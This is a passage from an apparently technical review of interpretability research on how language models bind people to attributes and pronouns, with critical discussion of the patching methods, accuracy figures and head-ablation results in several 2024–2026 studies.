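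Longer texts may need more than one such direction, because they can give several facts about each person. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used texts that mention, for example, where Sean and Jose were each born and now live. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, the vectors for the places form a grid, with one axis for the order of the people and the other for the order of the relations, such as birthplace and residence. Shifting a vector along one axis moved the model's preference towards the answer in the neighbouring cell, while disturbing vectors in random directions had little or no effect on accuracy.

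Prakash and colleagues (2024, 2025) also gave a position-based account. In what they call a "lookback", the last token of a group such as "Ann loves pie" collects information about the whole group, and a later token retrieves it through attention. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) report in *Mixing Mechanisms* that position explains the models' behaviour well with two or three groups, but that the evidence from the earlier studies is much weaker with seven.

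### Jam, ale or pie

Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of prompts in which three possible retrieval mechanisms lead to different answers. The original prompt begins "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" and asks what Tim loves. The second prompt begins "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea" and asks what Ann loves. They ran the model on the second prompt, saved the last token's vector just before the model retrieved the answer, and copied it into the run on the original prompt.

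| Mechanism | Information in the copied vector | Answer in the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | jam |
| Lexical | The group containing Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| No effect | None that the model uses | tea |

The positional mechanism uses the group's place in the list. The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question to find its partner. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that comes from the answer itself. Decoders need something like it for questions such as "Who loves tea?" In "Tim loves tea", the vector for "Tim" cannot contain information about "tea", which comes later, but the vector for "tea" can contain a pointer back to "Tim". When the question mentions tea, the model copies this pointer to the last token and uses it to find "Tim".

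The copied vector might contain the answer "pie" itself instead of a pointer to it. To check, the researchers changed the second prompt so that Ann loves cod, which does not appear in the original prompt. Copying the vector at the same layer no longer produced the second prompt's answer, as we would expect if the vector contained a pointer with nothing to point to. The same patch one layer later, after retrieval, did produce "cod", so the model does not just avoid answers that are missing from the prompt.

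### Lists of twenty groups

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians. Only Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B did all ten tasks.

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone when it pointed to the first or last group. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms became more important. The lexical mechanism mattered most when the answer came last in its group, and the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first. The pattern was similar across models and tasks. As the list grew from 3 groups to 20, the middle groups became harder to retrieve by position.

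The 20% figure understates the influence of position. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the one the positional mechanism pointed to, so the pointer was often imprecise rather than absent. The researchers therefore modelled it as a bell curve over the groups and the other two mechanisms as single spikes. The score of the answer in group *i* is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}.$$

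Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three mechanisms point to, and the *w* terms are learned weights. The bell curve $\mathcal{N}$ is centred on $i_P$, and its width σ depends on that group's position in the list. Each spike adds to the score of only one group.

For Gemma 2 2B on the music task, this mixed model's predictions had a Jensen–Shannon similarity of about 0.95 to the language model's, where 1 means the probability distributions are identical and 0 means they do not overlap. A purely positional model that always chose group $i_P$ scored about 0.44, lower than the 0.50 from giving every group equal probability, because it put all its probability on one answer while the language model's answers were spread out. Replacing the bell curve in the mixed model with a single spike lowered its score to about 0.85.

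The 95% figure comes from comparing the mixed model's predictions with the language model's average probabilities over 150 patched runs for each combination of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$. It is not the share of individual answers that the mixed model predicted. The researchers tested the mixed model on combinations it had not been trained on, but averaging removes much of the variation between prompts.

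Filler text made the pointers less precise. When the researchers spread about 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, position was almost useless for retrieving groups in the first half of the list, except the very first. Later groups remained easier to find. In accuracy scores, this could look like a general preference for recent items, but the errors should differ. An imprecise pointer leads the model to pick groups next to the right one, while a preference for recent items leads it to pick groups near the end of the list.

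### Implications for order swaps

An order-swap test usually has two candidates, one in the first slot and one in the last, where the positional mechanism was strongest. A head or model that chooses the right noun in both orders may therefore be relying almost entirely on the slot. Swapping the nouns and rerunning the model also cannot separate the three mechanisms, because they all give the same answer in an unpatched prompt. To separate them, researchers have to patch between prompts in which the mechanisms give different answers, as in the example with jam, ale and pie.

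The result may also depend on the number of candidates. A model that finds the right person by slot in a text with two people may rely more on names in a text with ten. Adding candidates to both versions of a prompt would show whether a head's behaviour in short sentences carries over to longer texts.

None of these tasks contains an ambiguous pronoun. The GPT-2 prompts repeat a name, and the binding tasks ask about an attribute or a person using a word that already appeared in the text. In "When Mark and John went to the store, he gave", a duplicate-token head has no earlier "he" to attend to, and gender does not distinguish the two men. A slot code could still help, for example if the model treats the first name as the default antecedent. But the model would have to choose a slot without a repeated word to guide it, and these experiments do not test that choice.

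## Binding, recency and stereotype in pronoun prediction

A task closely related to the retrieval tasks above asks the model for a pronoun instead of a name or an object. The prompt introduces one person with an occupation and a pronoun, mentions somebody else with a different pronoun, then returns to the first person and leaves a blank. A model could fill the blank with the pronoun it has linked to that occupation in the prompt, the most recent pronoun, or the one stereotypically associated with the occupation. Experiments on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo models suggest that all three affect the answer. The evidence about which heads are responsible is weaker, because the method used to find them involved swapping two sentences in a way that hides any head that works equally well in both orders.

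### The effect of one distractor sentence

In *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024) called this task pronoun fidelity and built a dataset for it, RUFF. A simple item of this kind would be "The accountant was full because she had just eaten. The taxpayer was tired because he had slept badly. The accountant said that ___ would check the return." The answer is "she". The last sentence names the accountant again, so people find the task trivial. Two annotators each filled in 600 blanks and got 99.8% right.

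RUFF covers 60 occupations and four pronouns: "he", "she", singular "they" and the newer "xe". Up to five distractor sentences, all about the same second person, can separate the introduction from the blank. The researchers tested 37 model variants with 11 million to 70 billion parameters. For most variants, they filled the blank with each pronoun and took the version to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, so random guessing would score 25%.

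Without distractor sentences, models mostly reused the right pronoun. Adding one lowered accuracy by an average of 34 percentage points. Decoders got steadily worse with each further distractor, while encoders did worst with one and then partly recovered. With five distractors, the encoder MosaicBERT was still right 87% of the time, compared with 37% for Llama 2 70B, a decoder about 500 times larger.

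Decoders and encoders also made different errors. As distractors accumulated, the share of decoder errors that repeated the distractor's pronoun rose to just under 85%. Encoders increasingly reverted to the pronoun they predicted for that occupation without any context. Gautam and colleagues suggest that encoders may use attention in both directions to connect the two mentions of the accountant, and that training on next-word prediction may make decoders favour recent words.

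That explanation is plausible, but results on RUFF cannot confirm it because the right pronoun always comes first. Always choosing the first pronoun would score 100%, as the researchers acknowledge, and always choosing the last would score zero whenever there is a distractor. The encoders' advantage could come from a preference for the first pronoun. Extra distractors also repeat the wrong pronoun, making it the most frequent as well as the most recent. Frequency cannot explain the drop after one distractor, when each pronoun has appeared once, but it could explain the decoders' further decline.

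*GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) is a German version of RUFF that uses the gender marking on German articles and nouns. "Die Tierärztin" is a female vet, so a model can predict the pronoun "sie" without an introduction. The seven models tested were almost perfect on masculine and feminine nouns without any context. Distractor sentences still lowered accuracy sharply, and most errors repeated the distractor's pronoun (86% for GBERT-base, a German encoder, after one distractor). A nearby pronoun can evidently override a grammatical cue in the sentence with the blank. GRUFF also introduces the right pronoun first, so it has the same limitation as RUFF.

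### Reasoning training

Models that write out their reasoning before answering might avoid such mistakes. *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* (Gautam, 2026) compares six Qwen and Llama models with versions that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. About three-quarters of that training data was mathematics, code and logic. Accuracy improved on all six pronoun datasets, by an average of 31% relative to the original scores. On RUFF with one distractor, however, the R1-trained versions were only slightly better than a random choice between the two pronouns in the passage.

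The improvement may come more from better instruction following than from better reasoning. Five of the six original models had no instruction training, so they often failed to give a usable answer. The exception, Llama 3.3 70B, got worse on RUFF without distractors after the reasoning training. Within the Qwen family, ordinary instruction training improved pronoun fidelity more than DeepSeek's training did, but DeepSeek's training helped more with working out whom a pronoun refers to. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results are a poor guide to current systems.

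Gautam also read the reasoning the model gave for 116 answers that changed from wrong to right, and judged 78% of it plausible. Some of it cited grammatical role or which noun was closest. Such reasoning is weak evidence about how the model chose its answers, because a model can write a plausible reason that had no influence on its choice.

### Three mechanisms

Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, looked for the causes inside ten instruction-tuned decoders from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 families. They used RUFF passages with at most one distractor and only the pronouns "he", "she" and "they". They tested three mechanisms:

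- Group binding retrieves the pronoun that the passage gave to the occupation. It leaves open whether the model finds the pair by position, by the repeated word or by a pointer from the answer.
- Recency repeats the last pronoun in the passage.
- Stereotype gives the pronoun that the model prefers for the occupation without context.

After each passage, the prompt lists the three pronouns in random order for the model to choose from. A head that copied the pronoun nearest to the answer would therefore copy one of these options rather than the distractor's pronoun.

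One distractor lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 83.2% to 51.2% and Gemma 2 9B's from 93.6% to 80.4%. Apart from the three mechanisms, some models also seem to prefer one pronoun whatever the passage contains. With a distractor, Llama 3.1 8B was right 97% of the time when the answer was "they", but only 33% for "he" and 24% for "she". OLMo 2 7B was right 99% of the time for "he" and 5% for "they". This preference is similar to the fixed preference for one noun that the term *b* captures in the decomposition of L.

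To separate the mechanisms, the researchers built three datasets of 14,400 items each. Each item pairs a base prompt, which the model answers, with a source prompt, which supplies activations to copy into the base run. In the source prompt, two mechanisms predict the same pronoun and the third predicts a different one.

| Dataset | Mechanisms that agree in the source | Mechanism it isolates |
|---|---|---|
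| GR | Group binding and recency | Stereotype |
| GS | Group binding and stereotype | Recency |
| RS | Recency and stereotype | Group binding |

In a GR source, for example, the passage calls a technician "she" and mentions nobody else, so binding and recency both predict "she", while the stereotype is "he". The published GS and RS examples are harder to follow. Their source passages also contain only one pronoun, so binding and recency should agree, but they are labeled differently. The recency label matches the distractor in the base prompt and may come from there.

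### Learning which part of a vector to copy

Copying a whole vector from source to base would transfer everything that differs between the prompts. Trinley and colleagues therefore used Boundless Distributed Alignment Search, a method that learns which part of the vector to copy. If *h* is the vector at the answer token in one layer, the patched vector is

$$h' = R^{-1}\big[(1-m)\odot R\,h_{\text{base}} + m\odot R\,h_{\text{source}}\big].$$

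The matrix *R* rotates both vectors into new coordinates. The mask *m* has a 1 for each coordinate taken from the source and a 0 for each coordinate left unchanged, and ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The inverse rotation returns the result to the model's own coordinates. If the mask has a single 1, this is the same as patching along one direction.

Training adjusts the rotation and the number of copied coordinates so that the model outputs the pronoun that a mechanism predicts. For example, if binding predicts "she" from the source and the model originally answered "they", the patch succeeds if the answer becomes "she". The score is the share of test items where the patch succeeds. In a first search through the layers of six models, every mechanism reached at least 0.60 in some layer, and Gemma 2 9B reached 1.00 for both binding and recency.

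These scores show that part of the vector can steer the answer in the way each mechanism predicts. They don't show that the model normally uses three separate mechanisms. Training can find a subspace that changes the answer but has little effect in ordinary runs, as happened with GPT-2's feed-forward network, and two searches could find the same subspace.

### Recency transfers differently

The researchers froze each subspace and tested it on all three datasets to find out whether the subspaces differ. Each cell lists the scores of the binding, stereotype and recency subspaces, in that order.

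| Model | GS (isolates recency) | GR (isolates stereotype) | RS (isolates binding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 / 0.59 / 0.68 | 0.65 / 0.60 / 0.32 | 0.55 / 0.60 / 0.49 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.47 / 0.63 / 0.89 | 0.33 / 0.40 / 0.13 | 0.36 / 0.50 / 0.83 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.35 / 0.34 / 0.74 | 0.63 / 0.68 / 0.57 | 0.30 / 0.33 / 0.53 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.54 / 0.54 / 0.73 | 0.80 / 0.82 / 0.58 | 0.56 / 0.61 / 0.75 |
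| Gemma 2 9B | 0.26 / 0.14 / 0.99 | 0.44 / 0.70 / 0.00 | 0.51 / 0.70 / 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.32 / 0.39 / 0.90 | 0.94 / 0.81 / 0.53 | 0.34 / 0.37 / 0.78 |

The recency subspace has the highest score on GS in all six models and the lowest on GR. The binding and stereotype subspaces tend to score high or low together. Trinley and colleagues conclude that recency is distinct and the other two overlap. The contrast is sharpest in Gemma, where recency scores 0.99 on GS and 0.00 on GR, and much weaker in OLMo 2 7B.

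The evidence that binding is a separate mechanism is less convincing. RS should isolate binding, but the binding subspace does not score highest on RS in any of the six models. Binding and stereotype may really overlap, since both start from the occupation, or the datasets may not separate them properly.

For some models, the "stereotype" is closer to a general preference for one pronoun than to an association between pronouns and jobs. Without context, OLMo 2 1B predicts "he" for all 60 occupations, including nurse and receptionist. OLMo 2 7B predicts "she" for all but five, but mostly predicts "he" when the passage contains a distractor.

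The researchers also found the mechanisms at different depths in the network and took this as tentative evidence that the mechanisms are separate. But the layers they report are inconsistent. For OLMo 2 7B, one table lists binding at layer 14 and another at layer 8.

### What the mixture explains

Next, the researchers combined the mechanisms in one model, much as Gur-Arieh and colleagues had done for lists of people and objects. They copied whole source vectors into the base run and recorded the probabilities of the three pronouns. They then predicted those probabilities from the pronouns *g*, *r* and *s* that binding, recency and stereotype would give. The score of pronoun *a* is

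$$\text{score}(a) = w_G\,\mathbf{1}\{a=g\} + w_R[r]\,\mathbf{1}\{a=r\} + w_S[s]\,\mathbf{1}\{a=s\},$$

and a softmax turns the three scores into probabilities. Across the ten language models, the Jensen–Shannon similarity between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.915 to 0.995.

Trinley and colleagues describe this as predicting 91–99.5% of model behaviour. Like Gur-Arieh and colleagues' 95%, these figures measure how similar the predicted probabilities are to the language model's, not the share of answers predicted correctly. If a language model gives "he", "she" and "they" probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the mixture predicts 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the similarity is 0.992, although the mixture picks the wrong pronoun. With only three options, even poor predictions can score well. If the language model's probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, a prediction of one-third each has a similarity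 of 0.83.

Mixtures with fewer mechanisms often do nearly as well.

| Model | All three | Without binding | Binding only | Recency only | Stereotype only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.970 | 0.974 | 0.949 | 0.966 | 0.932 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.908 | 0.960 | 0.991 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.953 | 0.975 | 0.959 | 0.946 | 0.928 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.898 | 0.926 | 0.915 |
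| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.915 | 0.915 | 0.700 | 0.856 | 0.870 |

In all ten models, the best single mechanism comes within 0.05 of the full mixture. The clearest example is OLMo 2 1B, where stereotype alone scores 0.991. The model's stereotype is "he" for every occupation, so the stereotype-only mixture predicts the same probabilities for every prompt. The full mixture scores only slightly higher, at 0.995, so its score is very weak evidence of how the model chooses between pronouns.

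Removing recency and stereotype together usually lowers the similarity most, which the researchers take as a sign that models rely mainly on those two. However, the comparison is uneven because recency and stereotype each have a separate weight for every pronoun, while binding has a single weight. Recency and stereotype can therefore also absorb a general preference for "he" or "they". The researchers also suggest that binding sometimes adds noise, since removing it raises OLMo 2 13B's score from 0.953 to 0.975. But setting the binding weight to zero in the full mixture would give the same predictions, so the mixture's lower score must come from imperfect fitting or from testing on different data, and is not evidence that binding adds noise inside the language model.

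### Searching for heads by swapping sentences

In the last part of the study, Trinley and colleagues looked for attention heads behind two possible routes to the predicted pronoun. A concept-level route would retrieve an occupation together with its pronoun and support both binding and stereotype. A token-level route would copy the last pronoun and produce recency. For each route, they used 50 prompts to find heads and another 50 to test them.

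Both searches swap the two context sentences. In the concept-level search, the clean prompt introduces a technician as "he", then mentions a customer as "she", and ends with a blank for the technician's pronoun. The corrupted prompt puts the customer's sentence first. The researchers ran the model on the corrupted prompt, replaced one head's output at the last token with its output from the clean run, and measured how much the log-probability of "he" rose. The token-level search exchanges the clean and corrupted prompts and scores "she", the customer's pronoun.

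Patching can only detect a head if its output differs between the two runs. A head that retrieves "he" for the technician in both orders has the same output both times, so patching it changes nothing. The table shows which pronoun each of three idealised heads would promote.

| Head | Technician first | Customer first | Concept-level score | Token-level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieves the technician's pronoun | he | he | zero | zero |
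| Copies the last pronoun | she | he | negative | negative |
| Copies the first pronoun | he | she | positive | positive |

The same result follows for heads that do some of each. Let *u* be the amount a head adds to the log-odds of the technician's pronoun over the customer's in either order, and let *v* be the amount it adds in favour of the last pronoun. Its total contribution to the technician's pronoun is *u* − *v* when the technician comes first and *u* + *v* when the customer does. If the effects simply add up, the concept-level score is roughly

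$$(u - v) - (u + v) = -2v,$$

and the token-level score is

$$-(u + v) - \big[-(u - v)\big] = -2v.$$

The binding term *u* cancels in both. As published, both searches therefore favour heads that promote the first pronoun. A head that copies the last pronoun would score below zero in the search meant to find it. A pure stereotype head would score zero, since the occupation is the same in both prompts. A head that points to a slot could score below zero in the concept-level search, because after the swap the technician's old slot contains the customer.

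A binding head could still score well in the concept-level search if it worked better when the technician came first. The study's appendix plots the scores of individual heads from both searches but does not test for heads that work equally well in both orders.

The blind spot affects only patching. An order swap still works for attention weights, because a head that follows content moves its attention with the noun.

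Swapping the pronouns instead of the sentences would avoid the problem. The technician is "he" and the customer "she" in one prompt, and the pronouns are reversed in the other, while the people stay in the same order. Patching from one to the other then gives a score of about 2(*u* − *v*) when the technician comes first and 2(*u* + *v*) when the customer does. The average of the two scores isolates *u*, and half their difference isolates *v*. Finding stereotype heads would require changing the occupation, for example from technician to nurse.

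### What removing the heads shows

After ranking the heads, the researchers zeroed the outputs of the top ones at the last token on the clean test prompts. The table gives accuracy before and after. The last column of each group shows the change in accuracy when they removed the same number of random heads.

| Model | Concept-level heads removed | Accuracy | Random heads | Token-level heads removed | Accuracy | Random heads |
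|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 1.00 → 0.96 | −0.04 | 21 | 0.48 → 0.76 | −0.04 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 11 | 0.94 → 0.16 | −0.07 | 72 | 0.80 → 0.44 | −0.22 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11 | 0.80 → 0.16 | 0.00 | 41 | 0.34 → 0.08 | −0.01 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 16 | 0.98 → 0.70 | 0.00 | 61 | 0.68 → 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 23 | 0.98 → 0.86 | −0.02 | 49 | 0.80 → 0.64 | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29 | 0.88 → 0.30 | −0.07 | 1 | 0.46 → 0.90 | −0.05 |

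The concept-level results are strong evidence that a few heads matter in some models. Removing 11 heads lowers OLMo 2 1B's accuracy from 0.94 to 0.16, while removing 11 random heads lowers it by only 0.07. The test prompts are new, so luck in choosing the heads cannot explain so large a drop. An accuracy of 0.16 is well below the 0.33 expected from guessing among three pronouns, which suggests that the model now tends to predict a wrong pronoun. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, the chosen heads matter no more than random ones.

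The role of these heads is less certain. In all the concept-level test prompts, the technician's pronoun comes first, so removing heads that copy the first pronoun would lower accuracy just as removing binding heads would. The forum analysis of GPT-2 small had the same weakness, since the subject was the first name in every prompt. The simplest check would be to remove the same heads and test the model on prompts that put the customer's pronoun first. If the heads bind pronouns to occupations, accuracy should fall again, and if they copy the first pronoun, accuracy should rise.

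The token-level results come close to such a check. Removing 21 supposed token-copying heads raises Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 0.48 to 0.76, and removing a single head raises Qwen2.5 7B's from 0.46 to 0.90. Trinley and colleagues conclude that the removed heads were copying the last pronoun and so competing with the concept-level route. But in the clean prompts they print for this search, the technician's sentence comes last, and the last pronoun is the right answer. If accuracy means the share of right answers, copying the last pronoun would have raised it. Removing heads that copy the first pronoun, which is wrong here, would explain the improvement better, but not why accuracy falls in the other four models. Alternatively, the paper's example may print the two orders the wrong way round.

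On the same reading, the accuracies before any removal are also evidence against a general preference for recent pronouns. All six models do better when the technician's sentence comes first than when it comes last. Llama 3.1 8B scores 1.00 when it comes first and 0.48 when it comes last. The smallest gap is in OLMo 2 1B, which scores 0.94 and 0.80. But each figure comes from only 50 prompts, and the two sets of prompts may differ in more than sentence order.

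### Singular and plural pronouns

In RUFF, the blank always refers to the person named at the start of the sentence. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* studies prompts in which the model has to select the referent. After "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", a natural next word is "them". If "bike" replaces "sister", a natural next word is "her", because people don't usually wave at bikes. The researchers generated 300 prompts of each kind and, of the plural ones, kept only those for which the model predicted a plural pronoun.

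They patched activations from the "bike" prompts into the "sister" prompts and measured how far the probability of the plural pronoun fell. In Qwen3 1.7B, they identified three groups of heads and named each after its apparent function.

| Group | Example | Attention pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun Interpretation | Layer 13, head 6 | From "he" to "John" and from "her" to "Mary" |
| Plurality Formation | Layer 17, head 9 | From the last token to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister" |
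| Pronoun Selection | Layer 23, heads 12 and 13 | From the last token to the nouns that the next pronoun will refer to |

Only the attention heads in layer 23 affected the output directly. Patching the Pronoun Selection heads' keys and values at "sister" strongly reduced the probability of the plural pronoun, while patching their queries at the last token had no effect. The queries are therefore interchangeable between the two prompts, and the result depends on the keys and values at the second noun. In GPT-2's repeated-name task, by contrast, the deciding information reached the name movers through their queries. The researchers then traced the values at the second noun back to earlier heads, and head 9 in layer 17 had the strongest effect. Similar groups of heads appeared in Qwen3 0.6B and GPT-2 medium.

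The circuit also responds to the word that joins the nouns. In a separate test, the model was much less likely to predict a plural pronoun after "Mary with her sister" than after "Mary and her sister", a difference psychologists have also found in people. The Plurality Formation head showed the same contrast, putting almost no weight on "sister" after "with".

The model also favored the plural pronoun over the singular one more strongly when the Pronoun Selection heads put more attention on the second noun relative to the first, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.77. These correlations appear to combine both sets of prompts, so much of the relationship could come from the overall difference between "sister" and "bike" prompts.

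The patched prompts differ in the second noun or the joining word, but the nouns always come in the same order. In the "bike" prompts, the Pronoun Selection heads attend to "Mary" although "bike" is nearer, so they don't always attend to the nearest noun. They could still prefer the nearest person, since "Mary" is the nearest person in the "bike" prompts, and head 12 gives "sister" more weight than "Mary" in the "sister" prompts.

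Swapping the names in the prompts would test this. The next word should be "her" after both "When John saw Mary, he waved at" and "When Mary saw John, he waved at", because "he" is John in each. After the swap, a head that attends to the nearest person would shift from Mary to John, while a head that follows the referent would stay on Mary. The plural version would compare "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at" with "When Mary and her sister saw John, he waved at". The swap also makes John the object, so a head that attends to objects would shift to him too, and the test would still need a control for grammatical role.
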